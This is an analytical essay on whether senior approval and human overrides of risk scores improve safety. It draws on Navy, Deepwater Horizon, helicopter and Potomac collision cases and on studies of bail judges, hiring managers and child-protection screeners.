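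A lapsed certificate also doesn't prove that a crew lacks skill. Admiral Bill Moran, the Navy's second most senior officer, told Congress that some ships had not been able to get inspectors aboard in time. The inspection group was 30 to 40 people short. Exhaustion was another likely cause of the accidents. One internal study estimated that sailors were on duty for an average of 108 hours a week, against a Navy standard of 81. Stars and Stripes reports that Navy investigators found fatigue contributed to both collisions.

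The stronger criticism is that the waivers had stopped working as a check. Admiral John Richardson, the head of the Navy, told Congress that they began as a real attempt to manage risk and turned into "almost a rubber stamp", which he called normalisation of deviance. The GAO found that more than two-thirds of the expired warfare certifications had been out of date for at least five months, so temporary exceptions had become normal practice.

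The Navy cancelled all of the plans in October 2017. The U.S. Navy's *Readiness Reform Oversight Committee* (2019) reports that fleet commanders then checked the staffing, training and equipment of the 18 ships based in Japan. They judged 15 ready for sea and kept three in port for more training and maintenance. Ships may still operate outside the new guidance, but only if someone notifies a four-star admiral.

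### Deepwater Horizon: a failed test that passed

On 20 April 2010, the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig was finishing work on a well for the oil company BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Workers had pumped cement into the bottom of the well to keep oil and gas out. To check the seal, they ran a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside the well below the pressure outside. If the seal holds, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows in.

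The crew released the pressure in the drill pipe several times, but it kept rising, at one point to 1,400 pounds per square inch. A second pipe into the same well, called the kill line, should have shown the same pressure, but it had no pressure and no flow.

One of the rig's crew attributed the difference to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid above a rubber seal pushed down and raised the pressure in the drill pipe. BP's supervisors on the rig accepted the explanation, relied on the kill line result and declared the test a success. Workers then continued replacing the heavy drilling fluid, which had been holding the oil and gas down, with lighter seawater. About two hours later, gas reached the rig and exploded. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked oil for almost three months.

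The national commission that investigated the spill concluded in 2011 that the test had clearly shown the well was not sealed. It also found that neither BP nor Transocean, the rig's owner, had a standard procedure for running or interpreting the test, and that BP did not require its supervisors to consult engineers on shore about a strange result.

The people on the rig had recorded the test as a pass, so no one needed permission to override a failure. The crew in the towing example similarly lowers its scores without changing anything about the trip, but the rig's supervisors seem to have believed their explanation. A rule that sends failed tests to a senior manager would not have helped unless someone else had decided what counted as a failure.

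### Two helicopters in bad weather

In the two helicopter accidents, the pilot made the decision and nobody more senior reconsidered it.

On the night of 10 March 2015, two Louisiana Army National Guard Black Hawks took off in Florida to train with a Marine special operations team. The briefed limits were a cloud base of at least 1,000 feet and visibility of at least three miles. Marine Corps Times' *Black Hawk tragedy*, which draws on the military's investigation, cites a witness who said that the senior pilot learned shortly before take-off that the cloud base was below 200 feet. He chose to fly. Both pilots of his helicopter became disoriented over dark water, and it crashed within minutes, killing all four crew members and seven Marines. The second helicopter had turned back less than three minutes before the crash.

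The article does not give the pilot's own reason for going ahead. He had more than 6,000 flight hours, and investigators said nobody objected because both crews respected him so much that they probably did not think to challenge him. The soldier who put the team together wanted someone "aggressive at getting things done" and had chosen him partly for that reason. Under the Guard's approval rules, a senior officer's signature covers only the flight as planned, so it offered no protection once the weather fell below the limits.

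The Calabasas accident involved a risk score. On 26 January 2020, a charter helicopter carrying the basketball player Kobe Bryant and seven other passengers flew into low cloud near Los Angeles. The pilot became disoriented and the helicopter hit a hillside, killing all nine people on board. The company was allowed to fly only when its pilots could see where they were going.

The pilot had filled in the company's risk form earlier that morning, and the flight scored as low risk. He did not update the form as the weather changed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found in 2021 that an updated form would have required him to consult the company's director of operations and prepare an alternative plan. It blamed the accident on his decision to continue into cloud, and thought he had probably put pressure on himself to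 complete the trip for an important client.

The score allowed the flight, so the pilot didn't override it. The form failed because it described the weather at one moment, and nothing required him to fill it in again. The NTSB also criticised the company for not checking that its pilots completed the forms correctly and consistently. Calling the director might not have stopped the flight, but it would have brought in someone who was not about to fly it.

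### What the cases share

In most of these cases, the people who went ahead were also responsible for getting the job done, and their earlier successes made the danger seem familiar. The O-rings had leaked and still sealed, the ships had sailed with lapsed certificates and come back, and the Black Hawk pilot had flown in terrible weather before. *Weak Signals, Hard Decisions* (Lengyel, 2026), by a former chief risk officer for NASA's human exploration programme, describes how organisations accept risks "by drift". People discuss a problem in so many meetings and emails that carrying on becomes the default, although nobody with the authority has explicitly accepted the risk.

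In the fatal cases, doubts also tended not to reach someone who might have acted on them. *Challenger*'s senior officials did not hear about the engineers' advice, BP's supervisors did not have to call the shore, and the Calabasas pilot did not have to call his director. The Navy case is a partial exception, because the fleet commander saw the waivers and approved them anyway. STS-121 differed most clearly from the rest, because the objections reached the person in charge in writing.

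Judging by the figures above, STS-121 would very probably have succeeded even if NASA had handled the dissent badly, so its success is little evidence that good handling made the difference. Six cases are also too few to separate the effect of a good process from luck, especially when only one ended well.

### The overrides that nobody investigates

These cases can't show how dangerous it is to override a warning, because nearly all of them came to light through an accident. Suppose crews override a limit 1,000 times, and ten of those trips end in an accident. Investigators will study the ten and find an override in every one. They will probably never hear about the other 990. If crews that obeyed the limit also had ten accidents in every 1,000 trips, the overrides would have added no danger, but the investigation reports would look the same.

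The cases include signs that many overrides ended safely. *Challenger*'s launch constraint had been waived for six flights in a row, and all six came back. Most of the Navy's ships in Japan sailed with lapsed certificates and did not have a fatal collision. At the STS-121 press conference, Hale said he could remember at least one earlier shuttle flight that went ahead after a manager recommended stopping to fix a problem. STS-121 is well documented largely because reporters were watching NASA closely after *Columbia*.

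Accident investigations also leave out warnings that people heeded. If Thiokol's managers had stood by their engineers and *Challenger* had launched safely on a warmer day, there would have been no accident to investigate.

An accident also changes how people describe the decisions that came before it. A senior officer praised the pilot's skill to the Black Hawk investigators by describing a flight they had made together in Iraq in almost no visibility. He said he "wouldn't want to have been with anyone else". If that flight had ended in a crash, investigators might have listed it as another failure to take the weather seriously.

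## Has scoring with senior approval reduced accidents?

A risk worksheet could prevent accidents even if the approving officer never refused a flight, because filling it in might prompt the crew to change its plan. So the test of the whole system is whether organisations have fewer accidents with it than they would without it. The available evidence, mostly from military and business aviation, doesn't show whether they do.

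### The Army's 2005 reform

In 2018, Brigadier General Frank Tate, the U.S. Army's director of aviation, said that accident rates had fallen fairly steadily for ten years. He partly credited a 2005 reform that made reducing risk a formal part of mission planning. Marine Corps Times quoted him as saying that "you can literally see the difference in our accident rates" since then.

Tate also explained how the reform might work. The Army used to send whichever crew was next on the schedule. After the reform, units assessed the mission first and replaced a junior crew if, for example, the flight had moved to night or the weather had turned bad. A worksheet could plausibly prevent accidents this way without a senior officer saying no.

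However, the article gives no accident rates from before and after 2005, so readers can't check the size or timing of the fall. It reports that Army aviation accidents rose by 6% between 2013 and 2017, although they fell slightly among the most-used helicopters. These figures are counts, so they also depend on how much the Army flew.

Other things changed over the same period, any of which could have reduced accidents. Night-vision equipment improved, and the Army began sending all its aviation units to Colorado for high-altitude training. It also trained crews for brownouts, when dust thrown up by the rotor hides the ground. Early in the Afghan war, pilots navigated unlit mountains with paper maps. By 2018, most of the fleet had digital cockpits, and one model of transport helicopter could more or less land itself in dust.

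The wars also changed, which could help explain the decline. The article calls this unlikely because the Army was busier than ever, but a busy year of flying in Europe may be less dangerous than a quieter one in Afghan valleys. The article doesn't compare accident rates by region.

The trend later reversed. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports that the Army had 1.90 Class A accidents per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal year 2024, its highest rate since 2007. Units were still scoring and approving their flights. Pilots had less experience by then, averaging 300 fewer flight hours than in 2013. Chance may also have played a part, since the rate came from only 15 accidents in flight. If the Army averaged 15 a year, it would still have 10 or fewer, or 20 or more, in about one year out of four. Neither this one bad year nor Tate's general comparison is good evidence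 of whether the approval system worked.

### Accidents in the National Guard

GAO's *National Guard Helicopters* (2023) has better figures. The Army and Air National Guard reported 298 non-combat helicopter accidents in fiscal years 2012 to 2021, in which 28 Guard members died. About 45 were serious (Class A or B, the two most severe categories).

The Army told GAO that its active and Guard units use the same standard worksheet, and that units can add local hazards to it. Yet the active Army had 1.69 Class A accidents per 100,000 hours, compared with 0.94 in the Army Guard, a statistically significant difference. Something other than the worksheet must have a large effect on accident rates, but this comparison doesn't show what either force's rate would be without the worksheet.

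GAO also looked at what investigators had blamed. The Army Guard had 40 serious accidents, but the Army could supply investigation narratives for only 26 because the other 14 entries in its database were blank. Most accidents had several contributing factors:

| Factor cited by investigators | Narratives, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Not following training standards, procedures or policies | 20 |
| Overconfidence, complacency or lack of discipline | 15 |
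| Losing track of what was happening around the aircraft | 14 |
| Poor teamwork or communication within the crew | 12 |
| Stressed, anxious or excited crew members | 9 |
| Weak leadership or supervision | 8 |
| How experienced the crew was | 7 |
| Improper risk management | 6 |

Improper risk management was the least common factor in the table, at 23% of the narratives. The share for all 40 accidents could be anywhere from 15% to 50%, depending on what happened in the 14 without narratives. GAO did not count overrides separately, so a crew that ignored a high score could be counted in the same row as one that left a hazard off the form.

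In the other 20 narratives, investigators did not cite the risk procedures, which suggests that a crew can complete the process properly and still crash. One possible reason is that the worksheets were out of date. Units had accident data, hazard reports and safety culture surveys, but did not routinely use them to revise the worksheets. One unit changed its worksheet to better account for the mix of experience in a crew, but only after that mix had contributed to an accident.

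As of May 2026, GAO listed two of its eight recommendations as implemented, both by the Air Force. Since October 2023, the Air Guard's helicopter wings have had to review their worksheets at least once a year, and inspectors check that they do. The Army agreed to set up a similar process and planned to change its safety regulation by the end of 2024, but GAO still lists that recommendation as open. The Army Guard flies about 98% of the Guard's helicopter hours, so the completed reform covers only a small part of the flying.

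### Most accidents happen on routine flights

Senior approval directs attention to flights that score as high risk. But *Four Themes in Army Aviation Mishaps* (Clark, 2021) reports that most serious Army accidents happen on missions that crews consider routine. Clark, an investigator at the Army's Combat Readiness Center, thinks units plan complicated missions in detail, with leaders at every level watching, and lose interest in routine ones.

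If so, close scrutiny may be keeping the complicated missions safe, and the Army should extend it to routine flights. But routine flights could also account for most accidents because there are so many. Suppose 95% of flights are routine and have one accident per 100,000 flights, while the other 5% are complicated and have five per 100,000. Routine flights would then produce 79% of the accidents, even though each complicated flight was five times as likely to end in one. Clark is describing his experience as an investigator and doesn't say what share of flights are routine.

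His account of how officers sign the forms is more worrying. In a 2017 accident that killed five people, the briefing officer and the pilot he briefed were friends who regularly signed each other's worksheets without a real briefing. That night the briefing officer noticed the hazard that later set off the accident. He mentioned it and suggested a precaution but wrote neither down, so the final approver got no warning from the worksheet. Clark says he has seen briefing officers make the same mistake in almost every accident he has investigated since.

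He also criticises units for listing an instructor pilot's presence as a precaution. All six Class A accidents he had worked on involved a flight with an instructor aboard. This evidence has the same weakness as his point about routine missions, because training flights often carry instructors and he doesn't say how many safe flights had one. The accidents do show that an instructor's presence doesn't guarantee safety.

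### A low-risk flight over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was on a training flight to test one of its pilots on using night-vision goggles.

The crew's worksheet initially rated the risk as medium for all three crew members. After precautions, the final rating was low in every category. The mission briefing officer and the company commander both signed it. The commander had the authority to give final approval, so the paperwork showed no override.

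The precautions included accounting for the crew's experience of flying in the area, reviewing the hazards along the route, and discussing turbulence and low light. The crew also had to stay at least 500 feet above the ground, except on published helicopter routes with a different altitude. The collision took place on one of these routes, along the river beside the airport, where pilots had to stay at or below 200 feet.

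The officers who signed the form lacked a more important piece of information. Helicopters and airliners had been coming close to each other near the airport for years, as the NTSB found when it gathered the data after the collision:

| Type of encounter near the airport | Average per month |
|---|---|
| Airplane and helicopter within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 390 |
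| Cockpit alert telling an airline crew to manoeuvre to avoid a collision | 15 |
| Airplane and helicopter on the river routes within 500 feet of each other | 5.6 |

Many of the 390 encounters may have been harmless, since pilots near the airport often kept their distance by watching each other, but the closer encounters were harder to dismiss as harmless. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation by the head of the NTSB's safety data group, reports that 49% of helicopters on the route where the collision happened had exceeded the route's altitude limit at least once.

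None of this appeared in the Army's safety reporting systems. Army pilots rarely filed reports, and the Army did not collect flight data that would have revealed the altitude breaches. The Department of Defense had told the services to monitor flight data, but an Army official testified that the requirement came without funding.

A higher score would have sent the form to a more senior officer, who might have asked harder questions but would not have had the missing data. The FAA had much of that data and had rejected air traffic controllers' proposals to move or remove the route. Approving flights one at a time is a poor way to discover a danger that becomes visible only across thousands of flights. Someone has to collect data on close calls, then either add the hazard to the form or close the route.

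### Business jets whose scores did not fall

The VanAllen Group collected flight risk assessment tool (FRAT) scores from ten corporate flight departments between August 2011 and January 2012. After three months, it asked the departments to try to lower their scores. *That's FRAT* (Darby, 2013) reports that the scores did not fall overall.

The flat average could hide a real improvement, because the second half of the study ran from November to January, when risk scores may be higher. Chamberlain's *Building a Viable Flight Risk Assessment Process in Business Jet Operations* describes a charter company whose flights averaged 15.2 points in winter and 11.6 in summer. The study of the ten departments had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether a similar seasonal pattern hid an improvement there. Even if scores had fallen, crews might just have been filling in the forms more generously.

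Its findings about which flights managers reviewed are more useful. The departments used different forms, so the researchers expressed each score as a percentage of the level that triggered a management review. Ferry flights, which move an aircraft without passengers, have four times the accident rate of passenger flights. The 318 ferry flights in the study averaged only 44% of the trigger level, and managers reviewed about 22 of them (7%). Another flight scored 65% of the trigger level, even though its two pilots each had less than 50 hours in that type of jet and landed at night on a 4,000-foot runway.

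One reason may be that the forms averaged 51 items, but only about ten concerned human factors such as fatigue, which play a part in about 70% of accidents and incidents. A ferry flight with a tired crew might therefore score well because the weather and aircraft were fine.

The departments rated the tool's effectiveness at 4.0 out of 5 on average and said it led crews to discuss risks they would otherwise have missed. That fits the Coast Guard's view that the discussion matters more than the risk score. But the departments were judging a process they had chosen to use, and Darby's article reports no accident figures.

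Chamberlain's charter company partly addressed the problem of overlooked flights by eventually requiring a risk form, whatever the weather, for every training flight, every ferry flight for maintenance and every trip at less than four hours' notice. It also based its review threshold on 734 completed forms. The average score was 13, and managers had to get involved once a score passed 22, a little more than one standard deviation above the average.

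This method identifies flights that are unusual for the company, which may not be the dangerous ones. If a company regularly flew tired crews into difficult airports, its average would rise, and so would the threshold.

### How rare accidents are

Even a unit with perfect records would struggle to tell whether its approval system reduced accidents, because serious accidents are rare. At the Army Guard's rate of 0.94 Class A accidents per 100,000 hours, a unit that flies 5,000 hours a year should expect one about every 21 years. Including Class B accidents raises the rate to 1.98, or about one accident every ten years for the same unit.

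Suppose the unit adopts a worksheet and then has no Class A accidents for ten years. The chance of such a run would be about 63% if the worksheet did nothing and 79% if it halved the risk. The commander would probably be pleased with the new system in either case, but the run would be only weak evidence that the worksheet reduced accidents.

The Army Guard flies about 200,000 hours a year, too few to detect a moderate improvement quickly. GAO compared the first and second halves of its ten-year period and found no statistically detectable change. The Class A rate went from 0.93 to 0.94. The Class B rate rose by almost half, from 0.84 to 1.25, but there were only 9 Class B accidents in the first half and 12 in the second.

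If a reform halved the Guard's Class A rate, analysts would need about 24 years of data from before it and 24 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. By then the Guard would have replaced most of its helicopters and pilots, so the comparison would also reflect those changes.

Counting minor accidents gives larger numbers, but Army officials told GAO that units probably underreport them. The officials also said that a new reporting tool and more training likely explain part of the increase in 2020 and 2021. A unit that took safety more seriously could therefore appear to become more dangerous because it reported more of its accidents.

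### The missing comparison

As with the cases in the previous section, accident files alone can't show whether a particular fault makes accidents more likely. GAO's figure for improper risk management puts numbers on the problem. Investigators cited it in 6 of 26 serious accidents. What this implies about the danger depends on a number that nobody recorded:

| Share of safe flights with improper risk management (hypothetical) | Accident risk compared with other flights |
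|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7 times as high |
| 23% | About the same |
| 40% | Less than half |

Experienced crews might skip steps more often and also fly better, so the last row doesn't imply that sloppy paperwork protects a crew. The accident files fit all three rows equally well.

Comparing flights with and without overrides has the same problem, because crews may override scores more often on urgent rescues at night, which are dangerous anyway. A fair comparison would need flights with similar scores, missions and conditions, some with an override and some without. The people judging the forms should also not know which flights crashed, so that hindsight doesn't bias them.

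An organisation would therefore have to keep the worksheet for every flight, including cancelled ones, for years instead of the 30 days in the Army's records schedule. Each record would need the first and final scores, what changed between them, who approved the flight, and whether the crew later departed from the plan. It would also need the time of each entry, because forms filled in after the flight would be useless for this purpose. At a safety meeting, Chamberlain's company heard from another operator whose crews openly filled in their forms afterwards, just to have something to hand in.

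Good records would allow a simple test of senior review. At the charter company, a flight that scores 24 gets a manager's attention and one that scores 20 does not, although the two are probably about equally risky. If the review helps, flights just above the threshold should have fewer problems than those just below it. The comparison would be valid only if crews did not adjust their answers to avoid the review. A stronger test would be to send some low-scoring flights, chosen at random, to senior review and compare them with the other low-scoring flights.

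Either test would need to measure an outcome more common than a crash, such as breaking an altitude limit. If 49% of flights broke the limit without the extra review and 39% did with it, comparing about 400 flights of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A busy unit could record that many flights in months. Commanders would learn whether the review changes how crews fly, but they would still have to judge how many accidents that prevents.

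## Do people who override a score decide better than the score?

Where researchers have measured it, most people who override a score do worse than the score would have, though a minority do better. The best measurements come from courts, hiring, child protection and medicine, where organisations record the score, the decision and the result for thousands of cases. Military and aviation units rarely record all three, so most evidence about a commander's judgement has to come from other professions.

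### A fact the formula lacks

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for overriding in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor says the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula, even a good one. Broken legs are so rare that the formula's data would include too few to show their effect.

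The broken-leg argument supports an override only when someone is sure of a fact that the formula leaves out and that nearly settles the outcome, such as a coxswain finding water coming through the hull. A commander's impression that the crew seems sharp today doesn't qualify, because the form already covers the crew and an alert crew can still crash.

Meehl worried that people would see broken legs, or decisive facts that a score misses, everywhere, and a few unnecessary overrides can undo the good ones. Suppose a score gives the right go/no-go answer on 800 of 1,000 flights. On 20 of the other 200, the commander knows a decisive fact and corrects the score. The commander also overrides the score on some of the remaining flights, on hunches that are no better than chance. About four in five of those overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one, so a little over 30 of them cancel out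 the 20 good ones.

Experts also tend to predict less accurately than formulas. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared the two, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were clearly more accurate than the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies and clearly less accurate in 6% to 16%. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas. However, the review compared separate predictions by experts and formulas, so it doesn't show whether an expert who sees a score can tell when to override it.

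### What a cancelled flight hides

It is hard to tell whether people who override a score decide better than the score, because we sometimes can't see what would have happened if they had decided differently. When a commander cancels a flight, nobody learns whether it would have gone wrong. Similarly, researchers can't observe what a defendant kept in jail would have done if released, or how a rejected job applicant would have performed.

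In this invented example, a commander reviews 100 planned flights and approves 50. Following the score would also have meant approving 50, but not quite the same ones. An "incident" is something fairly common, such as breaking an altitude limit.

| Score's advice | Commander's decision | Flights | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Go | 40 | 4 |
| Go | Cancel | 10 | Unknown |
| Cancel | Go | 10 | 2 |
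| Cancel | Cancel | 40 | Unknown |

The commander's 50 flights had six incidents, a rate of 12%. The score's rate depends on what would have happened on the ten flights in the second row. One shortcut is to assume that they would have had incidents at the same 10% rate as the 40 similar flights that took off. The score would then have had five incidents in 50 flights, and the commander would look slightly worse.

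But the commander may have cancelled those ten flights because they were unusually dangerous. If four of them would have had incidents, the score's total would be eight, and the commander would have done better. The score's incident rate could be anywhere from 8% to 28%, depending on how many of those ten flights would have had incidents.

Other officers' decisions can help estimate what would have happened on the cancelled flights, if a rota assigns flights to officers more or less at random. This commander approved 80% of the flights with favourable scores, and 10% of those approved had incidents. Suppose a bolder officer approved 90% of a similar set and 13% of those had incidents. A straight line through those two points gives an incident rate of 16% at full approval, or eight incidents in 50 flights. The bolder officer's higher incident rate suggests that the cautious commander was cancelling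 the right flights.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used a more careful version of this method to study bail judges, who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. The court assigned judges to shifts almost at random, so the researchers could use defendants released by more lenient judges to estimate how those jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. Without that estimate, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the score.

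### Judges who overruled the score

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's tool adds up points for factors such as age at first arrest and number of pending charges, then converts the total into a risk level from 1 to 6. It recommends jail for defendants at level 6 on the scale for new crimes and release for everyone else.

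The judges overrode the tool's recommendation in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the defendants the tool would have released, and released 54% of those it would have jailed.

A strict judge will see fewer released defendants get into trouble than a lenient one, so the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the tool had released the 80% with the lowest scores. This measures how well a judge identifies risky defendants, regardless of how much risk the judge accepts.

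On average, misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again, was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the tool. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests for violent crime, so a focus on preventing the most serious misconduct doesn't explain the judges' worse performance. Angelova and colleagues reported the same split between judges in the 2025 journal version.

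The result depends on an estimate of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody can check directly. The researchers estimated this in several ways and got similar results. The judges also had little chance to discover a decisive fact that the score left out. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally took place by video and lasted less than five minutes.

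### Managers who hired against a test

Hiring managers have more contact with the people they judge, but their overrides also seem to make results worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whom they liked.

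The test itself helped, as workers hired after a firm introduced it stayed about 25% longer. That matters because the typical worker in this job leaves after 99 days and spends the first few weeks in paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then looked at 445 managers who hired about 91,000 people with the test. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a worse colour while a better-rated applicant went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even after allowing for location and the mix of applicants.

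The researchers found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people, which might have made up for some loss of loyalty. They checked output per hour for about a quarter of the workers.

They could also track some of the rejected applicants, because managers sometimes hired them in a later month. Green applicants who had been passed over for yellow ones stayed about 4% longer than those yellows, a difference too uncertain to mean much. The evidence was clearer when a manager had chosen a red applicant first. The passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and the passed-over yellows about 12% longer.

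This is weaker evidence than the bail study because the firms did not assign applicants to managers at random. The data also omitted job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would seem to have ignored the test. The result still held in groups with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy, where this error was less likely.

### Doctors and prison staff

Research on doctors is more mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, which found that most departures from the treatment guidelines had no measurable justification. But they also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did. Doctors have good reason to treat their own families well, so some of those departures may reflect expertise.

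Prison and probation staff often have a formal right to change the risk level that an offender's score gives. In Canada, Stephen Wormith and colleagues (2012) studied these overrides in Ontario, and Jean-Pierre Guay and Geneviève Parent (2018) studied them in Quebec. Both teams found that the risk levels predicted reoffending less well after staff changed them.

### What the better judges did differently

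Angelova and colleagues found that judges who decided better than the bail score overrode it at a similar rate to judges who did not, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups also had similar politics and years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The difference seems to lie in how they used information the score left out. In a survey, the stronger judges said they put more weight on mental health, drug problems and ability to pay bail, while the weaker ones said they put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little, and too little to the specific warnings court staff added to the report.

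Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points over the next few work periods, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The earlier case had almost no bearing on those defendants, and the stronger judges showed no such drop. A commander who has just read about a crash may react in the same way to the next flight, even if the two have nothing in common.

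The bail and hiring studies point to different remedies. Managers who made more exceptions made worse hires, so a firm might gain from limiting exceptions. A limit on judges would restrict those who override well as much as those who override badly, because both groups override about equally often. It would be better to let only the good judges override, but even the researchers couldn't reliably identify them, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise even with an average of about 610 cases each.

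### Catching a faulty score

People do better than the score when it contains a mistake they can see. The clearest evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. In 2016, the county introduced a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the screen showed "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

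A technical fault then made some of the scores wrong. The software often used zero in place of information that was in the county's records, such as a family's history with public services. The staff didn't know about the fault, so it created an accidental experiment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and checked whether staff had followed the wrong ones.

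Staff often did not follow scores that were wrongly low. Among cases that showed a middling score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. The outcomes suggest they chose well. Of the families investigated in that range, more than half of those with wrongly low scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

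Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken markings, but also up to about a third of the correct ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues judged the staff mainly against the corrected score, so the study shows that people can notice a miscalculated score, but not that they predict harm to children better than a correctly calculated one. Nobody knows what happened to the children in cases that staff chose not to investigate, just as nobody knows how a cancelled flight would have gone.

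The staff were also unusually well placed to catch errors, because they could open the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. Similarly, a boat crew that can see waves can tell that a form listing calm water is wrong. A senior officer who receives only the finished form would be much less likely to notice the error.

### Changing the plan instead of the prediction

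A person can also improve on a score by acting to change the outcome it predicts. At Georgia State University, a computer system flagged students who were likely to struggle, and a small team of advisors met them and decided how to help. A randomised trial assigned 520 students to this programme and 517 to ordinary advising. After six years, the graduation rate was 7% higher in the programme group, but none of the other ten institutions in the trial saw a significant benefit.

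*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of the benefit might have come from the advisors' own judgement. The study used records of 5,269 meetings in which advisors chose from 20 kinds of help, such as correcting a timetable or sending a student to a careers adviser. For five kinds, the advisors' choices were linked to students' later results in a way that the computer's data could not explain. The researchers estimate that two out of three pieces of help were plausibly based on something the advisor knew that was not in the computer's data.

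In one case close to a literal broken leg, a student had a medical condition that made long walks impossible. The advisor arranged classes in nearby buildings, and the student got high grades that term. The advisor did not need to dispute any prediction about the student, because moving the classes removed the problem.

The study does not test overrides directly, because the old risk scores no longer existed and the researchers could not compare them with the advisors' choices. Schechtman and colleagues also prove that no amount of data on actions and results can establish expertise by itself. If an advisor gives extra help to the students in the most trouble, those students may still do badly, and the help will look harmful. Sending a second aircraft could look harmful for the same reason if a commander does it only on the worst nights.

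### Does requiring a human decision protect anyone?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee a government algorithm. It concludes that people generally can't provide the oversight many governments assume they can, because they accept bad advice and reject good advice. For example, London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

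Green mentions the child-protection study as an exception. Some of the other evidence comes from experiments with members of the public, including Green's own, but the courtroom findings show that professionals have similar difficulties. He doesn't recommend handing decisions to algorithms, but he wants agencies to show that their form of human oversight works before they adopt a tool, and to get public approval for it. Few of the sign-off systems used for flights and voyages would meet that standard, since hardly anyone has tested whether the approver's judgement improves the result.

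Kentucky's experience shows that a tool's influence can also fade. After the state made bail risk scores mandatory, the share of defendants released without having to pay bail rose by 13 percentage points. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016, according to law professor Megan Stevenson's research, described in The Intercept (2020). Stevenson said that judges were "going back to their prior ways". This is evidence that the judges increasingly ignored the tool, but release rates don't show whether they were wrong to ignore it.

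A person may also follow a score without agreeing with it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared Kentucky cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. A recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that the judges' decisions changed even though the risk predictions did not. Albright thinks the recommendation may have protected judges from blame if a released defendant committed a crime.

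*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews in four large American courts, found that judges selectively cited risk scores to justify punitive decisions. A commander who signs a green risk form may likewise value it partly as protection in a later inquiry. Counting overrides would therefore miss cases where someone distrusted the score but followed it to protect their career.

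### From judges to commanders

The 90% figure for bail decisions doesn't show that 90% of commanders do worse than their worksheets, because the bail score is harder to beat than most flight forms. Its designers chose factors that were statistically linked to misconduct, tested the tool on local defendants and updated it several times. Its predictions were nearly as good as those of a much more complicated algorithm. By contrast, experts usually choose the points on a flight risk assessment tool, and a risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A commander with only moderate skill could make better decisions than a form like that.

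The score on a military worksheet is partly the crew's opinion, so research comparing human judgment with formulas can't show whether to trust the crew or the commander when they disagree.

Commanders may also have a better chance than a bail judge of finding a decisive fact. They can phone the crew, ask for a new weather report or inspect the aircraft. But this access doesn't guarantee better judgement. The hiring managers could interview their applicants, and in the review by Grove and colleagues, experts did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included an interview.

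Commanders get far less feedback than judges. Most judges in the bail study made poor overrides even though misconduct was common, at roughly 16%. Serious flying accidents are so rare that a commander could make bad decisions for a whole career without seeing one. Higher command would find it just as hard to evaluate the commander. A commander who decided on one high-risk flight a week would need almost 12 years to reach 610 cases, and that number was too small to rate a judge.

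A commander's purpose is also harder to measure than a bail judge's. Bail judges in the city could legally consider only the risk of misconduct, so the researchers had a single result to count. A commander may knowingly accept a high risk to attempt a rescue, and comparing incident rates alone would make that commander look like a poor forecaster.

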